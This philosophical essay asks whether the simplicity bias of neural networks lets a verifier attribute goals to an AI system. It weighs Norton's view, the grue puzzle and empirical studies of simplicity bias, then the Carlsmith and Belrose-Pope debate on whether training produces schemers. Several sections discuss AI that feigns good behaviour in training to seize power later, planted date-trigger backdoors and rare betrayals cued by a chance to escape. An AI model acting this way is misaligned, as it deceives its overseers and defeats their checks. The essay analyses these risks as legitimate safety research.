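John Norton thinks the search for one privileged vocabulary is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that an appeal to simplicity works only when it stands in for facts that people already know. He gives the example of a line of alternating left and right bird tracks on a beach. We assume that one bird made them, not two one-legged birds hopping in step. But when tracks criss-cross the sand in every direction, we assume a flock, even though one very busy bird could have made them all. We base both judgments on what we know about birds, not on a preference for fewer of them.

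Norton concludes that a short description is a good guide to truth only if its language suits the facts. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) addresses the worry that this makes any defence of simplicity circular, since we can show that simplicity works only by assuming a world that favours it. The paper argues that a preference for simplicity can still be good method relative to a chosen set of hypotheses. In learning theory, a simpler set gives a better guarantee that whichever of its hypotheses fits the sample best will also do well on new cases. But the standard guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover runs after T if the date affects what the system does.

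Under Norton's approach, a verifier can use facts about a particular system to justify choosing "green" over "gred", but there is no general code for goals and so no general lengths. If the system has no access to the date, and its training never rewarded a change of target, the verifier has good reason to expect that it will keep going to green. If someone with access to the training data could have planted a date trigger, as Hubinger and colleagues did, a vocabulary in which "reach green" is short provides no protection against it.

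## Using the trained network's own encoding

Norton would have a verifier rely on particular facts, including a system's training history. Training arrived at the finished network because some solutions were easier to find than others. A verifier could therefore measure each goal in the network's own encoding, which made those solutions easier to find, instead of in human words or the vocabulary of physics. If the maze agent's network could represent colours more simply than places, language A would be the right language for that agent, even if a different language suited another agent. This proposal is appealing because the verifier has to discover the encoding rather than choose it.

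### What "simple for a network" can mean

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes several meanings of "simple". "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program you get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This measure still depends on the choice of language, and Carlsmith isn't sure when the constant in the invariance theorem is small enough to ignore. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the network uses for the algorithm. This measure requires no rewriting, and there is a reason to expect training to favour algorithms that use fewer parameters, since the parameters left free can do other work that earns reward.

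A function can also be simple in the sense that random weights often produce it. Developers usually start training from random weights, which produce some functions far more often than others. We can assign the more frequent functions shorter description lengths in bits.

Finally, a goal can have a short description given what the network has already learned. A network that recognises both green squares and corners may need only a few more parameters to steer by one of them, however many it took to learn the concept. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) describes a related measure for language models, called prompting complexity, which it attributes to Cosma. Cosma defines it as the length of the shortest prompt that makes a fixed model produce a given text when its output involves no randomness. A verifier could adapt this to goals by looking for the shortest prompt that makes the model pursue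 each one. But a model that has learned to refuse requests for deception would need a long prompt to deceive on request, and that wouldn't show that it has no deceptive goal of its own.

### Functions that random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how often different functions occur in a very small network. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so any function the network computes can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

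Let P(x) be the probability that random weights produce the function x. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply the bound

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b),

where K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The constants a and b don't depend on x. They depend on the map from weights to functions, and so on the architecture.

The bound comes from turning probabilities into descriptions. A program that contains a description of the architecture and of the distribution of the random weights can compute how probable each function is and give the more probable ones shorter codes. A function with probability P(x) then needs a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so its complexity is at most that number plus the length of the program. A very probable function must therefore be simple unless the architecture takes many bits to describe.

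The length of this program has the same role as the translation constant between two machines. An architecture built to compute one complicated function half the time still satisfies the bound, because describing the architecture requires describing that function. For the seven-input network, the constant may even make the exact version of the bound useless, because none of the network's functions takes much more than 128 bits to describe, and the network itself probably takes more than that in any ordinary programming language.

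Carlsmith suspects that the theoretical result is fairly empty, since it seems to apply to any distribution over weights. Any outcome that is probable under a distribution has a short code for someone who already knows the distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues grant that the theory proves only that any bias would take this form, not that a network has one.

The evidence for a bias toward simple functions is experimental. In samples of up to 10 billion random parameter settings, the frequencies of the functions followed a regular curve. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the curve implies probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of new patterns found when reading a function's outputs as a string. Frequency also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for a function, and with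 measures of how easily its output changes. Some functions were regular by one of these measures but not by another.

Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order of the 128 inputs, and shuffling them can make a regular function look random. A function's frequency doesn't depend on that order, so using the network's own encoding removes one of the verifier's choices.

However, networks usually get their final weights through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not random sampling. SGD changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's errors. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared two variants of SGD with an estimate of what random sampling would find among the weight settings that fit the training data. Individual functions had similar probabilities under SGD and under the random-sampling estimate, though with some scatter.

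### Changing the strength of the preference

These results left open whether simplicity explains why networks do well on new data, because researchers could rarely change the preference for simple functions and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used the same seven inputs and a network with ten layers of 40 units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function called tanh. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution and varied its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. In samples of 100 million weight settings, the preference for simple functions weakened as σ_w increased. It barely changed in networks that use ReLU, a common alternative to tanh that replaces negative numbers with zero.

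The researchers then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half. The network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer mistakes than the one with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

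The network with σ_w = 8 still has a strong preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This isn't enough to make a simple function the likely result, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every bit, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it halves only with every second bit, a function of 100 bits is about a trillion times less likely than one of 20 bits, but there are so many more 100-bit functions that together they are about a trillion times more likely.

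The rate at which probability falls with complexity also matters to a verifier who compares only two functions. If their complexities differ by 20 bits, the odds in favor of the simpler function are about a million to 1 if the probability halves with every bit, and about 1,000 to 1 if it halves with every second bit.

In one experiment with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues found no solution above a complexity of about 70 in 10,000 samples from the network with σ_w = 1, and none below about 70 from the network with σ_w = 8. Both networks had the same layers and data. The verifier doesn't choose this encoding, but a developer can change it by changing σ_w before training begins.

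The network with σ_w = 1 also tended to learn a function simpler than the target. This is consistent with the worry that training may replace an intended goal with a simpler one, although a function of seven bits is very different from a goal.

Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in larger networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, though these networks were too big for the full calculation. A larger σ_w again led to more mistakes on new images. Their paper is about why networks generalise at all, and they suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training method introduces. A verifier therefore can't simply infer a language model's encoding from its random starting weights.

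### Transformers and language models

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers, the architecture used in most language models, are more strongly biased toward simplicity than LSTMs, an older architecture for text. It also describes work from 2023 as showing that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits their training data. RASP is a programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do, and it is perhaps the closest thing yet to a network's own description language. But it is a language for transformers in general, and the same review reports that changing the activation function, for example from ReLU to tanh, can change a network's bias toward simplicity.

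Researchers also disagree about how to measure the simplicity that transformers favour. A common measure is average sensitivity, the average change in the output when one item of the input changes. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), this measure doesn't fully explain the behaviour of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, whose outputs depend on a small part of the input. The paper proposes measuring noise stability instead.

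The training method also affects how strongly a network prefers simplicity. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that SAM, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent, has a weaker preference for simplicity when it trains transformers. A strong preference isn't always an advantage. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which researchers used the "extreme simplicity bias" of transformers to construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn. The paper also mentions networks designed to prefer complex functions.

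There is now a theorem that connects transformers directly with Kolmogorov complexity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that run the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. Many developers use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Musat proves that the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function f approaches

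K(f) / log₂ K(f),

in suitable units, as K(f) grows. A function with a complexity of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size.

This supports the idea that small weights mean short programs, but it doesn't determine which reference machine a verifier should use. The theorem holds for every optimal machine because the constant that separates two machines becomes negligible as K(f) grows, but "reach green" is too short for us to ignore that constant. Musat also notes that the result concerns only the best possible weights, which training may not find. The findings for random weights in very large networks of this kind are partly negative. Depending on how the weights are drawn, either networks with small weights almost never occur, or almost all the networks never produce any output.

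### Green and gred at the sensor

The network's encoding does better against Goodman's puzzle. Suppose a network receives one bit for whether a square is green or red, and another for whether the date is before T. "Go if the square is green" depends only on the colour bit, so flipping the date bit never changes the answer. "Go if the square is gred" depends on both bits, and flipping either one always changes the answer. All the training data come from before T and fit both rules, but a network that favours low sensitivity will tend to learn "green".

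If the sensor instead sent one bit for gred or reen and one for the date, the result would reverse. But cameras respond to wavelengths in the same way before and after T. Goodman's two languages are formally symmetrical, but the system's wiring breaks the symmetry, which justifies favouring "green" without appealing to human usage or perfectly natural properties.

Engineers also choose how the network is wired, including what inputs it receives. Feeding it prepared data, such as the difference between today's price and last quarter's, makes some goals simpler to describe in the network's encoding and others more complex. That choice is at least a fact about the system, and the verifier can look it up.

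### Whether training favours schemers

A dispute about the danger of advanced AI depends partly on which of these notions of simplicity is relevant. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. If it isn't a schemer, it has to value the coins, the reward or something that nearly always goes with them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, because doing well in training now might help it get any of these later. According to the *counting argument*, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming.

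Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument in this strict form, since training may not be equally likely to select each goal. Suppose there are 2^100 goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't, and each step of training can halve the number of goals that remain. Then 100 steps of pressure against scheming would cancel the advantage, and 100 steps is a very small part of a large training run. Carlsmith still gives some weight to a vaguer version of the argument, that scheming is a serious possibility because there are many routes to it. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that a system will be a schemer after standard training, if it is goal-directed, somewhat better than human and understands its situation.

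According to the *simplicity argument*, a schemer's goal can be almost anything, so training can pick a very simple one. Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters this would save. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1 per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. But a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so it saves only the parameters needed to use the concept as a goal. In a model with 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

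How strongly a saving of 50 parameters supports the simplicity argument depends on why simplicity matters. The saving is tiny if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing. But if simplicity matters because random weights produce simple things more often, and each bit halves the probability, the same 50 bits give odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith's point about training steps also applies here, since 50 steps that each halved the odds would cancel them.

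Carlsmith also points out an odd prediction. If training selected strongly for simple goals and the simplest was "maximise hydrogen", we should expect a schemer with that goal, even if all its training concerned gold coins.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both arguments and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They apply the counting argument to a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. The functions that fit those examples but fail on other sums vastly outnumber the ones that work, yet the network learned to add. Networks can represent the bad functions too, since researchers who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new data found some that fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance elsewhere.

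Belrose and Pope object to the simplicity argument because "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "short in a language where likely outcomes have short codes", then calling schemers simple only repeats that they are likely. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and also rejects it as an argument. If "simple" refers to the biases that networks actually have, Belrose and Pope think the evidence counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when a subtle cue suggests that it could escape.

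A commenter on their post replies that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. Suppose that a network's weights contain 100 bits. A function that fixes 10 of them leaves 2^90 settings for the rest, and one that fixes 30 leaves 2^70, so the first function has about a million times as many settings. On this view, one should count settings of the weights instead of functions, and the network that learned to add is no longer a counterexample.

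The later experiments support parts of both positions. Mingard and colleagues' random learner did no better than chance where the trained networks succeeded, so Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions equally gives the wrong answer. But the networks succeeded because simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings, as the commenter argued. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, limits the argument to cases "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. The disagreement is then about whether the bias of a particular kind of network is such a reason.

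A bias towards low sensitivity is good evidence against frequent, erratic changes of behaviour but much weaker evidence against one rare betrayal, so it helps Belrose and Pope less than it may seem to. Suppose that a model behaves well unless ten particular bits of its input are all 1, which happens once in 1,024 random inputs. Adding this exception to a function raises its average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes to an input that would alter the output, by at most 10/512, or about 0.02, however dramatic the change in behaviour. By comparison, a function that just copies one input bit to its output has an average sensitivity of 1.

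One commenter on the CoinRun agent points out that putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, so the preference for simple rules helped the developers. Another commenter replies that this agent couldn't have schemed in any case. A capable schemer would also collect the coin wherever it was, so varied training data wouldn't expose it in the same way. A schemer's extra planning would take more computing time, and Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simple goal. None of the experiments on small networks measures how these two effects compare in a system capable of scheming.

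### From a function to a goal

Even a verifier who knew exactly how likely training was to produce each function would not yet have a goal. Suppose that a maze network has passed all its training runs, and that the bias of its architecture gives these probabilities for what it will do in new mazes:

| Behaviour in new mazes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always goes to green | 0.30 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.35 |
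| Goes to green if it is near, otherwise to the corner | 0.25 |
| Something else | 0.10 |

If the third behaviour belongs to an agent that wants green but can't see far, green is the more likely goal, at 0.55 against 0.35. If it belongs to an agent that wants the corner and is easily distracted, the corner is more likely, at 0.60 against 0.30. The network's encoding supplies the numbers in the table, but the verifier has to decide how to group the rows.

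The bias also cannot distinguish between interpretations that predict the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a planner that pursues green well and one that pursues the opposite goal badly give the same policy. Both interpretations therefore correspond to the same function, with the same frequency.

This would change if networks stored their goals separately. Carlsmith bases the estimate of 50 bits on a picture from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a model has a "goal slot" that points to one of its concepts. If a verifier could find such a slot, the pointer's length would be the goal's length in the system's own language. Carlsmith doubts that one should rely on this picture. Belrose and Pope expect training not to produce such slots, since keeping the goal separate from the skills used to pursue it is inefficient and usually works less well than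 training the whole network for its task.

They also argue that a stored objective might not be the system's goal. A hospital system might use a language model to propose plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest score. Its code contains the objective of minimising lawsuits. But with a huge number of proposals, the system might choose a plan that merely exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to clean the room for ever and never operate. It wouldn't plot to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. So "avoids lawsuits" is a poor predictor of the system's behaviour, even though it correctly describes the stored objective.

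Belrose and Pope hold that talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour, much as Dennett does. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, which are usually flies. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one the frog is after, and objected that natural selection couldn't settle it. Belrose and Pope reply that nothing in the physical world has a goal with such precise content. On their view, people may attribute a goal to an AI system if the goal "compactly explains its behavior". But an explanation is compact only relative to a language, so the goals people may attribute still depend on the language they choose.

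### Predicting a goal and interpreting one

Suppose two teams train tanh networks, one starting from σ_w = 1 and the other from σ_w = 8, and by coincidence both end up with the same weights. Before training, a verifier should have made different predictions about them, because the first network was more likely to learn something simple. After training, the networks are physically identical and will behave the same way in every situation. If the right language for a system's goals is the one that made solutions easy to find during its training, the verifier might have to attribute different goals to them. An interpretationist will find this absurd, and so will a representationalist who thinks the goal depends only on what is inside the network now.

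In a more realistic case, developers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one, as they often do. If the copy were perfect but had a different architecture, the two networks would behave identically, but their encodings would rank functions differently by simplicity. A representationalist could accept that the networks have different goals if their internal states differ, but someone who interprets systems by their behaviour alone could not.

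The bias toward simple functions is evidence about what training is likely to produce, so it becomes less relevant as the verifier learns more about what training did produce. It remains useful for situations that nobody has tested. A verifier who has seen a network go to green in every maze before T can't yet observe what it will do afterwards, but the bias is evidence that it will keep going to green. This is an ordinary prediction about a physical system, and experiments on similar networks can show how reliable it is.

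Carlsmith adds a reason to be careful about extending the preference from functions to goals. Training methods may favour simple functions partly because patterns in the world are often simple, so methods with this preference succeed. Unless there are objective moral truths, there is no true goal for a simple guess to match, so a preference for simple goals wouldn't help a network learn in the same way.

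Some questions about a system can be answered by predicting its behaviour. An operator deciding whether to leave the maze agent running after T needs to know where it will go, but doesn't need to identify its goal. Deciding whether to put a lamp at the dim junction for the agent's own sake takes more than a prediction, because the agent that wants green and the agent that wants to avoid it compute the same function, yet only one of them would be better off with the lamp.
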